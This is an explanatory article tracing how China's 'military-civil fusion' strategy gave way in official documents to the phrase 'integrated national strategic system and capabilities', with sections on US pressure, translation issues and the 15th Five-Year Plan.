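# How China's "military-civil fusion" became the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities"

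## Military-civil fusion and its stated goal, 2015 to 2018

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's strategy for developing civilian and military technology, industry, talent and infrastructure together. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, declared it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new party commission to run it in 2017. From about 2019, the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) replaced the term in most of China's main public documents. Xi had already used the phrase in 2017, alongside "fusion", to describe the result that fusion should bring about. Some have nonetheless interpreted the change as a retreat under American pressure, others as concealment or a move to a broader policy.

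### What fusion asks for

Resources move in both directions between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Spin-off (军转民, roughly "military turns civilian") means putting defence factories, technology and staff to civilian use. China did this on a large scale in the 1980s. *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology* (Stone 2021), a guide from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reports that the defence industry spent more than 3 billion yuan on 475 civilian production lines, and that the makers of Jialing motorcycles, Changan cars and Changhong televisions all began as defence companies. Spin-on (民参军, "civilians join the military") means using civilian firms and technology for military purposes. Stone traces that term back only to 2005. US export controls are meant to block spin-on. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata 2024) notes that American semiconductor technology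 turned up in a supercomputer for developing Chinese hypersonic missiles.

Xi set out the demands in a speech to the commission on 20 June 2017. China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017) gives the main points in official English. He called for lower entry thresholds and better market-access rules for companies outside the defence sector, so that more of them would bring technology, capital and skilled people to military work. The armed forces were to draw on the civilian economy for weapons, logistics and training. Ministries and provinces were to plan infrastructure for both civilian and military use from the start, above all in fields such as the oceans, outer space, cyberspace, biology and new energy. Universities take part through training and research, which can benefit either the military or the civilian side. For example, the military's National University of Defense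 Technology was the main developer of the Tianhe supercomputers, which also serve civilian enterprise groups.

Tobin and colleagues count shipbuilding as a success of fusion. They report that China's third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, shares assembly facilities with commercial hulls, some of them for foreign customers. Foreign merchant orders can therefore help sustain a yard that also builds warships. Chinese law directs commercial shipping firms to support the military, and cooperation agreements with Japanese, South Korean and German shipbuilders have given China access to advanced designs. Tobin and colleagues' assessment is a fair description of how the yards work, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi's strategy achieved, because they date the start of China's rise to 1999, when it had 5 percent of the world's merchant tonnage.

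### From combination to fusion

The party had a version of the idea under every leader. Mao Zedong was using a slogan about balancing the needs of army and people in 1942, and "military-civil integration" (军民结合, *junmin jiehe*) entered the vocabulary of the defence industry in the 1950s. The term was most prominent under Deng Xiaoping, when it mostly concerned what defence factories should produce. Jiang Zemin preferred "locating military potential in civilian capabilities" (寓军于民). Hu Jintao then replaced *jiehe*, "combination", with *ronghe*, "fusion", and urged a path of fusion "with Chinese characteristics" at the party congress of 2007. Chinese strategists often compare *jiehe* to a mechanical merger, in which forces add up, and *ronghe* to a chemical reaction, as an aero-engine executive quoted by Stone does. In practice, fusion covers education, emergency management and new technologies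 as well as the arms industry. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, a short study from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the shift through China's Five-Year Plans. The term "military-civil fusion" first appears in the 12th plan (2011–2015), which uses it four times, and the 13th (2016–2020) uses it ten times, though these counts measure emphasis rather than spending or results.

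### A national strategy and a commission to run it

Xi's use of the term grew more ambitious in steps. Chen (2018), in *中共現階段「軍民融合」發展戰略之研究*, a study from Taiwan of fusion's current stage, records that he called for "deep fusion" in March 2013 and for its "deep development" that November. Xi raised fusion to a national strategy on 12 March 2015, in a speech to the military's delegates at the yearly session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. China Daily's *深入实施“军民融合”发展战略* (2015) reported the call to implement the strategy in depth. Xinhua (2015), the state news agency, reported that Xi also wanted supervision and accountability for the work within a legal framework.

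On 22 January 2017 the Politburo, the party's leading committee, decided to create a central commission, headed by Xi, with the authority to enforce this. Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) describes it as the central agency for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major issues of fusion. It answers to the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's handful of top leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges efforts to boost integrated military and civilian development* (2017), its deputy heads were Li Keqiang, who was then premier, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, all members of the Standing Committee. The commission therefore outranked any ministry. Since Xi also chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, neither the civilian nor the military bureaucracy could easily deny the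 other's right to give it orders.

At its first full meeting, on 20 June 2017, the commission adopted working rules, a list of immediate tasks and a guideline for setting up local counterparts. According to Zhao's *Call to merge civil and military work* (2017), it also approved rules for its standing office. A meeting on 15 October 2018 dealt with a guideline on the legal basis of fusion and included a demand for legislation in every major area, according to Xinhua's *习近平:加快推动军民融合深度发展* (2018).

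### The goal behind the later wording

The new phrase first appears in full in Xi's speech to that first meeting. Xi listed reforms to institutions, resources and standards, then stated their purpose, in the official English version, as to "build an integrated national strategic system and capability". The Chinese phrase, 军民一体化的国家战略体系和能力, specifies that the integration is between the military and civilian sides. In *一体化的国家战略体系和能力构成与构建研究*, a study of how such a system is put together, Huang Chaofeng and Ma Junyang (2019) date the phrase to this speech and call it the ultimate goal of fusion. Tsuchiya (2024) gives the same date and interpretation in *中国・軍民融合発展戦略の新展開*, a Japanese report on the strategy's new phase.

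Four months later Xi put both terms into one sentence of the report to the 19th Party Congress. The party would "achieve greater military-civilian integration, and build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", in the official translation that China Daily's *军民融合战略 the strategy of military-civilian integration* (2019) prints beside the Chinese. The goal no longer began with the two characters 军民, "military-civilian". Huang and Ma treat this as a tightening of the phrase. Concealment would be an odd explanation, because the clause just before mentions fusion in full, and the same congress wrote fusion into the party charter. The phrase also cannot have started as a response to American criticism, since according to Tobin and colleagues senior US policymakers paid fusion little attention before 2018, though such criticism may have helped to promote the phrase later.

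People who wrote about the goal also treated it as wider than the strategy from early on. Huang and Ma, who work at the National University of Defense Technology, place two systems under it, one for national security and one for national development. Those systems in turn cover the seven national strategies of the 2017 congress report, which include rural revitalisation, regional development and sustainable development. Fusion is one of the seven and also the "main lever" for joining up the rest. Huang and Ma want to stop these strategies from running separately, duplicating each other's spending and sometimes working against each other. They judge that the commission had largely solved the problem of design at the top, but that the middle and lower levels still did not connect. They also concede that there was little research on the phrase and that much of it was policy commentary. Their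 account is an academic article rather than a party decision, but it supports the argument that the later wording stands for a broader policy.

*China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, gives the phrase a different history. According to the paper, Xi first spoke of an "integrated national strategic system" in August 2016, at the headquarters of the Strategic Support Force, then a new branch of the military, and added "capabilities" only in March 2023. Xi did visit the headquarters on 29 August 2016, as Zhao (2016) reported the next day in *Xi calls new PLA branch a key pillar, stresses innovation*. But the summary of his remarks on Xuexi Qiangguo (学习强国), the party's study app, has 一体化的国家战略能力, an "integrated national strategic capability", which lacks "system" and includes the term the paper dates to 2023.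 Xi may also have said "system" that day, since a summary can leave words out.

The Chinese text of the 2017 congress report already has 体系和能力 ("system and capabilities"), as does the October 2022 report, so the claim about 2023 is wrong. Ding and Tang (2023) quote both reports in *中共軍民融合概況*. The 2016 speech is best described as a forerunner, but even there the words come at the end of a passage on fusion and describe what fusion should build.

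### Set phrases and their translations

Chinese politics relies heavily on set phrases, so individual words matter. Stone compares these phrases to slogans because they are short, easy to repeat and rarely given an official definition. Party theorists and specialists work out the meaning afterwards, and even authoritative Chinese writers sometimes mix up similar terms. Such short phrases can be ambiguous. For example, "both nuclear and conventional", a phrase in the strategy of China's missile force, could describe separate stocks of weapons or a single missile that takes either warhead. *Jun* and *min* are just as ambiguous. Depending on context, the pair can mean the armed forces and the people, the defence economy and the national economy, or security and development.

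English translations complicate the terminology further. The table gives each main term with a literal translation and the English used in official or specialist texts.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 军民结合 | military-civil combination | "civil-military integration" | Stone, as a common translation |
| 军民融合 | military-civil fusion | "civil-military integration" | China Daily, 2015 |
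| 军民融合 | military-civil fusion | "military-civilian integration" | 19th Party Congress report, 2017 |
| 中央军民融合发展委员会 | Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission | "central commission for integrated military and civilian development" | Xinhua, 2017 |
| 军民一体化的国家战略体系和能力 | military-civil integrated national strategic system and capabilities | "integrated national strategic system and capability" | China Daily, speech of June 2017 |
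| 一体化的国家战略体系和能力 | integrated national strategic system and capabilities | "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" | 19th Party Congress report, 2017 |

These English versions use "integration" or "integrated" to translate three different Chinese words: *jiehe* (combination), *ronghe* (fusion) and *yitihua* (unification). Their readers therefore can't see that Hu moved from the first to the second. The word "fusion", which worries foreign governments, does not appear in them, so a search of official English texts for "military-civil fusion" may find nothing even from the years when Chinese leaders used the term constantly.

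English translations of the goal phrase are also inconsistent. Xi repeated the phrase on 1 August 2017, at the ceremony for the army's 90th anniversary. The next day China Daily's *Highlights of Xi's speech at rally marking PLA's 90th anniversary* (2017) rendered it recognisably as "a national strategic system and capacity in military-civilian integration". In the later official translation, *Build Our Military into a World-Class Force* (Xi, 2025), the army must "build a national strategy and the capacity to advance this integration". This turns the goal of fusion into a means of promoting it, and a reader without the Chinese could not connect the sentence with the phrase that later replaced "military-civil fusion".

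### What an omission can show

Where a phrase appears matters as much as how often it appears. Generally, party documents outrank state documents, and five-year documents outrank annual ones. The highest is the party charter, the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party, which only a party congress can revise. The general secretary's report to the congress sets the party's line for the next five years. Between congresses, the Central Committee issues decisions, including its recommendations for each Five-Year Plan. The government expands these recommendations into the full Five-Year Plan outline, which the National People's Congress approves in March. The premier's government work report, also presented in March, covers a single year. Ministry plans, provincial papers and press commentary rank lower, although they often contain more detail about what officials are actually doing.

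Drafters reuse set phrases from one text to the next, so when an established phrase disappears from a congress report or a Five-Year Plan, someone very probably decided to drop it. Its absence from one year's government work report is much weaker evidence of a decision. Neither absence reveals the motive or proves that the policy has ended, since offices, regulations and contracts can outlast a slogan. Whether the policy continued has to be judged from other evidence. Tobin and colleagues believe that Beijing talked about the policy less from 2019 in reaction to US criticism but did not retreat from it, and they base the second view largely on shipyards, satellites and supercomputers.

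## How the term left official documents, 2018 to 2021

The term "military-civil fusion" disappeared from China's main public documents in about two years. It was still in the premier's government work report in March 2019. It was missing from the next work report in May 2020, the party's recommendations for the 14th Five-Year Plan that October, and the full outline of the plan in March 2021. American officials were attacking the strategy by name for much of the same period, so any claim about why the term disappeared depends on the order of events.

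| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Central offices order a clean-up of rules on fusion | |
| By July 2018 | Foreign ministry defends fusion against charges of technology theft | State Department officials take up the issue |
| March 2019 | Last government work report with the term | |
| June 2019 | Industry ministry drops fusion as a category of model zone | |
| 24 October 2019 | | Vice President Pence's speech |
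| 13 January 2020 | | Secretary of State Pompeo's speech |
| 22 May 2020 | Work report omits the term | |
| 29 May 2020 | | Proclamation on student visas |
| October 2020 | Recommendations for the 14th plan omit the term | |
| 12 November 2020 | | Order on investment in Chinese companies |
| March 2021 | Outline of the 14th plan omits the term | |

### The clean-up of 2018

In February 2018 the general offices of the party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission issued a notice ordering a "clean-up" (清理) of rules and documents on fusion. *国家戦略としての「軍民融合」の現在* (Ito 2026), a Japanese study of the strategy's current state, suggests that this notice may help explain why the term later disappeared from industrial policy. If so, the change began within China, before the US government had said much about fusion.

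The notice was unlikely to be a first step towards dropping the term, because the clean-up was meant to remove obstacles to fusion. According to a Xinhua summary in Zhengzhou Daily (2018), officials had to check rules dating back to the start of the reform era against 14 criteria in four groups. They were to look for rules that did not suit the modernised armed forces and their new command structure, and for rules that hindered joint planning or the movement of technology, people, money and information between the military and civilian sides. They were also to find rules that kept capable private firms out of defence work or contradicted one another. Xinhua's *China to clear outdated regulations on military-civilian integration* (2018) reported that the agencies would then revoke or amend what they found. The office of Xi's fusion commission was to inspect the results.

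Officials also kept using the term afterwards. A call for exhibits on the Beijing city government's website, for a military technology exhibition planned for September 2018, lists the commission's office as a co-organiser. The exhibition's theme combined "fusion" in basic strategic fields with faster progress towards the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", so the organisers evidently saw no need to choose between the two phrases. The review may have led some ministries to rewrite their categories and forms, which would be a domestic cause for changes in low-ranking documents, but it does not explain why a Five-Year Plan would leave out a national strategy.

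### The omissions of 2019 and 2020

The earliest omission was in the industry ministry's scheme for model industrial zones, through which cities apply for recognition of their industrial clusters. From 2010 the scheme had a category for clusters that joined military and civilian production. Under the 2011 rules, at least 70 percent of such a cluster's output had to be dual-use goods, civilian goods based on military technology, or military goods from civilian firms. Ito found that the ministry called this category "combination" (军民结合) until 2015 and "fusion" in 2016 and 2017. The ministry invited no applications in 2018. Its call for applications of 21 June 2019 omitted the category and grouped applicants under general headings such as equipment manufacturing, electronics and software. The ministry rearranged the whole list at once, so the omission may have been routine.

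*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Martinson, 2026) traces the term through higher-ranking documents, which are stronger evidence. Every government work report from 2014 to 2019 contained the term. The defence white paper of July 2019 mentions it only in passing, in a section on the Strategic Support Force, and the official English version translates it as "aligning civil and military endeavors". Xi seems to have last used the term in public that year, but this is hard to establish because the party publishes only some of a leader's remarks.

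The work report of May 2020 dropped the term "military-civil fusion", and journalists noticed immediately. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* reported that observers believed the policy was continuing out of sight. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defence economy at the University of California San Diego, told Ho that fusion "remains a top priority for the Xi regime", perhaps more so because of growing technological competition with the United States.

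The Central Committee's October 2020 recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan also omitted the term "military-civil fusion", which was stronger evidence that it was being dropped than its absence from one work report. Stone and Singer (2021), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, compared the recommendations with the earlier framework for fusion and found that much of it remained. The party still wanted to reform the defence industry, coordinate development in key regions and emerging fields, harmonise standards and strengthen the system for mobilising the country in war. It also repeated the goal of an integrated national strategic system and capabilities, which Stone and Singer translate as a "unified system of strategies and strategic capability".

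Parts of the bureaucracy still used the old name in their own work. Around June 2020, according to Stone and Singer, the National Bureau of Statistics began collecting "MCF development data" in key provinces and said it would not publish the results, for national security reasons. The premier had left fusion out of his report only weeks earlier.

### What the 14th Five-Year Plan says instead

The 2016 outline of the 13th plan has a subsection on fusion and singles out the sea, space and cyberspace for it. The 14th plan's outline does not contain the term. Its defence chapter calls instead for 军民科技协同创新, collaborative innovation in military and civilian science and technology, and for 军民统筹发展, coordinated military-civilian development. It also keeps the goal, 构建一体化国家战略体系和能力 ("build an integrated national strategic system and capabilities").

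In *China outlines technology priorities for 'new era'*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Grevatt wrote that the March 2021 draft highlighted the importance of "military-civil fusion". Grevatt used that name for the policy, but the passages quoted from the draft do not contain it. In Grevatt's translation, the government was to "strengthen the co-ordinated military-civilian development" of seven fields: the sea, space, cyberspace, biology, new energy, artificial intelligence and quantum technology.

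The policy is easy to recognise from this list, even without its name. In his speech to the commission in June 2017, Xi had named the first five fields as priorities for fusion. The clean-up notice of February 2018 repeated them and added artificial intelligence. The 2021 outline lists the same six in the same order, then quantum technology. The 2018 notice had also already used the replacement wording, 军民统筹, "military-civil coordination", as the name for one of its four groups of criteria. The outline kept *junmin*, "military-civil", removed *ronghe*, "fusion", and expanded the list of fields from three in the 13th plan to seven.

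The wording about coordinated development is much closer to what fusion had meant in the previous plan than the substitute Stone and Singer suggest. They point to "unity between the PLA and the people", a phrase in the October recommendations that recalls Mao's early writings. That phrase concerns relations between the population and soldiers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

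### Washington's campaign against fusion

By the time the outline appeared, American officials had been criticising fusion for almost three years. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, recalled in *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy* (Ford 2020) that he had stressed the problem since joining the State Department in 2018. The issue reached a wider audience on 24 October 2019, when Mike Pence, then vice president, said in a Washington speech, *US-China Affairs* (Pence 2019), that Beijing had "smashed the barriers between civilian and military technological domains" and that all companies in China, foreign ones included, had to share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in Silicon Valley in January 2020 that China's companies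 and researchers were obliged, "under penalty of law", to give the armed forces access to their technology, Deccan Herald reported.

These speeches were part of a deliberate effort. At a briefing in March 2020, published as the U.S. State Department's *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020), a senior official described them as "awareness raising" and said that American diplomats were making the same case to other governments. The department was also looking harder at export controls, and Washington had widened its screening of foreign investment. The official's main example was a small nuclear reactor that the Chinese military had worked on designing before handing the project to China General Nuclear Power, a state company looking for foreign partners to help develop it. A version of the reactor could power a floating station in the South China Sea.

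Two presidential measures later in 2020 put the term into American legal texts. On 29 May, *Proclamation 10043* (Trump 2020) barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any entity that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy". It made some exceptions, such as for fields of no use to the strategy. Graduates of a university that advertised its part in fusion could now lose their visas. The proclamation defined the strategy as actions to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to military use. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, objects that this definition describes technology transfer in general and misses most of what fusion policy does, which is to open up China's closed defence industry.

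The investment order of 12 November, *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Communist Chinese Military Companies* (Trump 2020), banned Americans from buying securities in 31 companies, including Huawei, China Mobile and the camera maker Hikvision. It said China used fusion to compel civilian companies to support its military. But the order covered these 31 because the Defense Department had designated them under a 1998 law on Chinese military companies, so it would have covered them even if China had avoided the word "fusion".

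### Did Chinese law compel companies to share technology?

Kania and Laskai accept that fusion matters for American security, but they dispute the legal duty that Pence and Pompeo described, because they found no statute that obliges companies to take part. The investor Peter Thiel had said that a change to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the military. Kania and Laskai believe he had confused the state constitution with the party charter, which binds only party members and lists fusion as one of seven strategies for them to carry out.

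China's legislature put a law on military-civil fusion on its agenda as early as 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but made little progress in 2019 and 2020. Kania and Laskai suggest that officials had not yet settled questions such as who owns the intellectual property when defence and commercial firms work together. The military would have had less need of such a law if companies had already been under a clear duty to share.

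A State Department official argued more specifically in March 2020 that the National Security Law and the National Intelligence Law together compel any Chinese person or company to cooperate with the security services when asked. Kania and Laskai agree that these laws are broad and vague enough to cause concern. They also think the party-state can force a company to hand over a technology without any law. But they see no sign that it does so routinely, and they argue that coercion could not produce weapons that depend on thousands of suppliers. Even regulators sometimes struggle to get what they want from companies. When China's internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi stalled and then delivered it as paper printouts.

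The participation figures support them. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors could not obtain the licences needed for full participation, which is hard to reconcile with Pence's claim about foreign firms. Pompeo was right that the party could pressure individual companies, but he presented that power as a general legal duty, for which the evidence is poor.

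### Beijing's reply

The Chinese foreign ministry never conceded that fusion was improper. In July 2018 its spokesperson, Hua Chunying, called it "a common practice of the international community, including the United States", according to the Chinese news site DBW. She denied that China used it to steal foreign technology and said it was meant to coordinate defence with economic and social development. In March 2020 the ministry protested after Ford described fusion as one of the most pressing threats to American security, according to CGTN's *China slams U.S. for defaming its military-civilian integration policy* (2020). That December, in remarks carried by China Daily, Hua accused Washington of smearing the policy and said that America's own version dated from before the First World War.

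The comparison has some merit. Kania and Laskai note that Chinese scholars also apply the term *junmin ronghe* to the United States, and regard it as the country where fusion has gone furthest. The State Department's official conceded that the US military also draws on civilian talent, but saw a difference in that the United States and its partners had promised not to divert dual-use technology to military purposes, while China diverted it deliberately and often without its partners' knowledge. Hua's answer about common practice does not address that charge, although her 2018 denial of theft addresses part of it.

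Global Times' *China opposes US' insidious attack on civilian-military integration* shows that Hua was still defending the policy in January 2021, after the party had left the term out of its recommendations for the new plan. Journalists' questions made the subject hard for the ministry to avoid, but it did not reply that China had moved on from fusion.

### Was American pressure the cause?

Liza Tobin, who co-wrote *Beyond Fusion* and was director for China on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, gives the most direct account of American influence. She told The Wire China that the administration had made "an explicit policy choice" to talk about fusion more, and that "we made it radioactive, and in their discourse, they went into retreat." Tobin was in a good position to know what Washington intended, and the State Department's March 2020 briefing confirms that there was a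 campaign, but she is less well placed to know why Chinese drafters acted as they did and has some interest in the campaign having worked. Stone and Singer are more cautious and count American criticism as "part of the reason".

The dates fit this account fairly well. Criticism in 2018 did not lead to a quick removal, since the term was still in the work report of March 2019. The term was gone from the report of May 2020, after the speeches by Pence and Pompeo. The two presidential measures that used the term cannot have started the change, because the visa proclamation came a week after that report and the investment order came after the October recommendations. At most, they gave drafters another reason to leave the term out of the March 2021 outline. The model zones lost their fusion category four months before Pence spoke, so either the earlier, quieter criticism or a domestic cause must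 explain that change.

Companies later treated the term as a liability. The Wire China found that at least 18 listed companies had disguised the name of a state fund that gave them money, the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, set up in 2018. In their shareholder reports, some deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" and others replaced them with asterisks. The companies had an obvious reason to hide the connection, because two of the fund's largest shareholders, the electronics group CETC and the aircraft maker AVIC, were on the list attached to the November 2020 order. Their filings are only indirect evidence of what the drafters of party documents were thinking.

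The main domestic alternative explanation is that fusion had entered a new phase. Stone and Singer suggest that the strategy may have achieved its near-term aim of building institutions, allowing the party to emphasise the long-term goal. They add that this would not mean fusion had succeeded, and the low share of private firms in defence work suggests that much of the original task remained. A new phase also would not have required dropping the old term, since officials had used the two phrases side by side in 2017 and 2018. American pressure better explains why *ronghe* disappeared even from a passage that kept fusion's list of fields. When the older term became a liability, the drafters could replace it with a phrase that was already approved, the goal of 2017.

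## The new wording from the 20th Party Congress to the 15th Five-Year Plan, 2022 to 2026

Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022 did not mention military-civil fusion. Five years earlier, he had put the strategy and its goal, to "build" integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities, in one sentence. The 2022 report kept the goal but changed "build" to "consolidate and enhance" (巩固提高), as though these strategies and capabilities already existed. Xi repeated the new wording to military delegates in March 2023, and it became the title of a chapter in the 15th Five-Year Plan outline, published on 13 March 2026.

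### What the leaders called for

The congress report briefly explains the phrase. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* (2023), by Arthur Ding and K. Tristan Tang, reprints the official English translation of the passage. The military and civilian sides were to coordinate their strategies and plans, align their policies and share resources. The party would also reorganise the defence industries, improve mobilisation and the reserve forces, and modernise border, coastal and air defence. The rest of the passage covers public awareness of defence, honours for soldiers and services for veterans, which have little to do with fusion.

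On 8 March 2023, Xi met the armed forces' delegates to the annual session of the legislature and set the aim of "maximizing China's national strategic capabilities", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities* (2023). He called for joint innovation in science and technology, stronger capabilities in emerging fields, more resilient supply chains, coordinated construction of major infrastructure and larger national reserves.

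The Chinese text is more military in tone than Xinhua's English summary. In an excerpt in 习近平论强军兴军, a collection of his remarks on the armed forces, Xi says the defence industry should serve "a strong military and victory in war" (强军胜战) and tells officials to build, manage and use the national laboratories well. The English summary omits both points and keeps only the words about supply chains from the sentence on the defence industry. Xi had stopped talking about "military-civil fusion" in public, but the Chinese text still includes the word *ronghe*, "fusion", in a call to fuse the strategic plans of different fields.

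Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report on 5 March 2026, and the legislature approved it a week later, according to Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026). IDSA notes that Li again recommended consolidating and enhancing the integrated system.

The Five-Year Plan outline has the most detail. Its chapter 56, in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), is a single dense paragraph. It opens with the three demands of the 2022 congress report, on planning, policy and resources, and then gives the government a list of tasks:

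- speed up work on strategic capabilities in emerging fields, and improve the "green channels" (绿色通道), or fast-track procedures, that bring advanced civilian technology into military use;
- build an advanced defence industry, improve the purchasing of equipment and make military and civilian standards interchangeable;
- have the armed forces submit their requirements for defence construction, and make major infrastructure meet them in full;
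- improve the protection of important targets;
- strengthen mobilisation and the reserve forces, coordinate mobilisation with emergency management, and share teams, facilities and general-purpose equipment.

The chapter uses both halves of the term 军民融合 but never combines them. 军民, "military-civil", appears in the demand for common standards and in the principle that the two sides form one whole (军民一体). 融合, "fusion", appears in a sentence about fusing "new quality productive forces" (Xi's name for industry based on advanced technology) with "new quality combat forces". The drafters evidently had no objection to either word, but they avoided the combination that had become a label abroad.

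### How often the press used the phrase

The new wording took years to become common. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, counted mentions of 一体化国家战略体系 ("integrated national strategic system") in People's Daily, Liberation Army Daily, Science and Technology Daily, Xinhua and the defence ministry's website. Mentions averaged fewer than 20 a year from 2017 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022 and reached 127 between January and September 2023, mainly because of Xi's speech in March.

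The rise is too steep to be an accident, but the early figures may be too low. Official texts of 2017 wrote the phrase with an extra particle, as 一体化的国家战略体系, and a search for the exact characters used in Cheung's chart would miss that form. State outlets also reprint each other's reports of leaders' remarks, so a single speech can produce many hits. Cheung gives no matching count for "military-civil fusion", so the figures show when propaganda officials began to promote the new phrase but not how far it replaced the old one in the same newspapers.

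Cheung considers two explanations for the quiet years. Either the idea had not taken hold in policy, or the authorities did not want foreigners to notice it. Cheung thinks the evidence "leans heavily" towards the second, though the count fits both. Cheung also predicted that Beijing would publish few if any official policy documents on the subject. Chapter 56 is a partial exception because it puts the phrase in a heading of the country's best-known plan, but one paragraph is too short to set out a detailed policy.

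### What "system" and "capabilities" mean

No leader has defined the phrase in public, so most explanations have come from scholars, many of them in the military. Cheung relies on an April 2023 article by Lian Zhenyu and three colleagues, analysts at the Academy of Military Sciences, the armed forces' main research institute. They describe the "national strategic system" as a process in which the state joins its related strategies into "an organic whole". "Capabilities" are the ability to organise, coordinate and use strategic resources, strategic power and strategic means for national goals. The first half of the phrase therefore does not refer to an organisation, so Cheung shortens the whole to "national strategic integration".

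Other Chinese scholars, whom IDSA summarises, stress that capabilities include both resources and the state's ability to turn them into results. A full grain store, for instance, would be a resource, and the ability to deliver the grain where it is needed in a crisis would be part of a capability. These scholars divide the system into a security half and a development half, as Huang and Ma did in 2019. The security half alone covers some twenty fields, including territory, culture, finance, food, data, the deep sea and the polar regions. The list is so broad that it gives little guidance on what any particular ministry has to do.

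Xi's speech of March 2023 is more practical. Cheung draws six priorities from it:

1. collaborative innovation on strategic projects, with the national laboratories and technological self-reliance;
2. faster development of strategic capabilities in emerging technologies;
3. a more resilient and better organised defence industry;
4. larger strategic reserves, and coordinated infrastructure and resources;
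5. better coordination of development with security, and of the economy with defence;
6. support for the military's goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding, and for its longer-term rise to world class.

The last two differ from the others because in the Chinese text they are Xi's reasons for the policy, not tasks within it. Cheung also lists specific technologies under the second priority, such as quantum information, neuroscience and deep-sea technology, that come from the 14th Five-Year Plan. In the published speech, Xi mentions only "emerging fields".

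### What carried over from fusion

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023), its annual report to Congress, lists six "systems" that made up the military-civil fusion strategy. The table compares them with the 2023 speech and the 2026 plan, and adds two elements that the later wording brought forward.

| Element | Under fusion | Under the later wording |
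|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | Join it to civilian industry and admit more private firms | Kept in the speech and in chapter 56 |
| Research | Share dual-use research between military and civilian bodies | Kept; the speech adds the national laboratories |
| Infrastructure | Build military requirements into ports, railways and networks; set common standards | Kept; chapter 56 adds the protection of important targets |
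| Skilled people | Train and exchange experts across both sides | No item in chapter 56 |
| Logistics | Use civilian suppliers for food, housing, health care and transport | No item in chapter 56; chapter 55 asks for modern military logistics |
| Mobilisation | Prepare the economy and society for emergencies and war | Kept; chapter 56 asks for shared teams, facilities and equipment |
| National reserves | Not one of the six systems | In the speech; the plan deals with them in chapter 52, on economic security |
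| National strategies | Link development strategy with security strategy | Scholars include every major strategy; chapter 56 asks for joint military and local planning |

The Pentagon's list places mobilisation and readiness for war within fusion, though both are often taken for later additions. Fusion's mobilisation system was to draw in all relevant parts of society and the economy "for use in competition and war", along with the state's emergency management. The emphasis did change. Cheung believes that preparation for war is at the heart of the newer concept and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharpened this focus. In May 2023 General Wang Haijiang, who commanded China's Western Theater, wrote that the invasion had shown a new form of "hybrid warfare", in which fighting is mixed with political, financial, technological, cyber and cognitive warfare. A policy limited to arms factories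 and dual-use research would be too narrow for such a war.

Reserves are more plausibly new. Xi included them in the 2023 speech, and an army that expects a long war or a blockade would clearly want stocks of fuel and grain. But the 2026 outline covers grain, oil and minerals in a separate chapter, in the part on national security, and chapter 56 does not cover them.

The largest addition is the coordination of all national strategies, which appears mainly in the scholars' accounts. The plan gives the integrated system one chapter out of 62, in the part on defence, and that chapter consists largely of familiar tasks from fusion. If the system stood above every other strategy, one might expect it to frame the whole plan. The concept is much broader than fusion, but the programme that officials must carry out is about the same size, and its chapter is narrower on training and logistics.

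### The case that the policy deepened

Cheung makes the strongest claim that the policy has expanded, calling the new version "a bigger, bolder, and broader undertaking" than fusion. Cheung argues that Xi is uniting the most strategic parts of the economy, technology and national security, and is moving the country's priorities from economic growth towards security. Much of the support comes from the 2023 speech and the Chinese definitions, so it is good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of what officials had done by the time Cheung was writing, only seven months after the speech.

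Cheung is also not quite consistent about how the two policies relate. Cheung calls the new policy the successor to fusion, which Beijing had "shelved" by the end of the 2010s, yet the study's diagram includes the fusion strategy among the new policy's components. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Elsa Kania (2023) instead described the integrated system as what fusion had been meant to create all along. Xi had similarly told military delegates in March 2018 that fusion was a prerequisite for the integrated system, according to the Jamestown Foundation article.

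The Pentagon's 2023 report also supports the view that the policy continued under a new name. It states that Chinese leaders had adopted "lower profile rhetoric" about fusion, as they had about other programmes that worried foreigners, without changing their basic goals. The government had treated *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan to replace foreign technology, in a similar way. In June 2018, after foreign complaints, it ordered the media to play down the plan's name but largely continued the policies. The report is less reliable on timing, because it dates the move away from "military-civil fusion" to early 2022, by which time the main public documents had already dropped the term. It also says that provincial officials in charge of fusion were already using the new phrase, and avoiding the old one, in the months before the 2022 congress.

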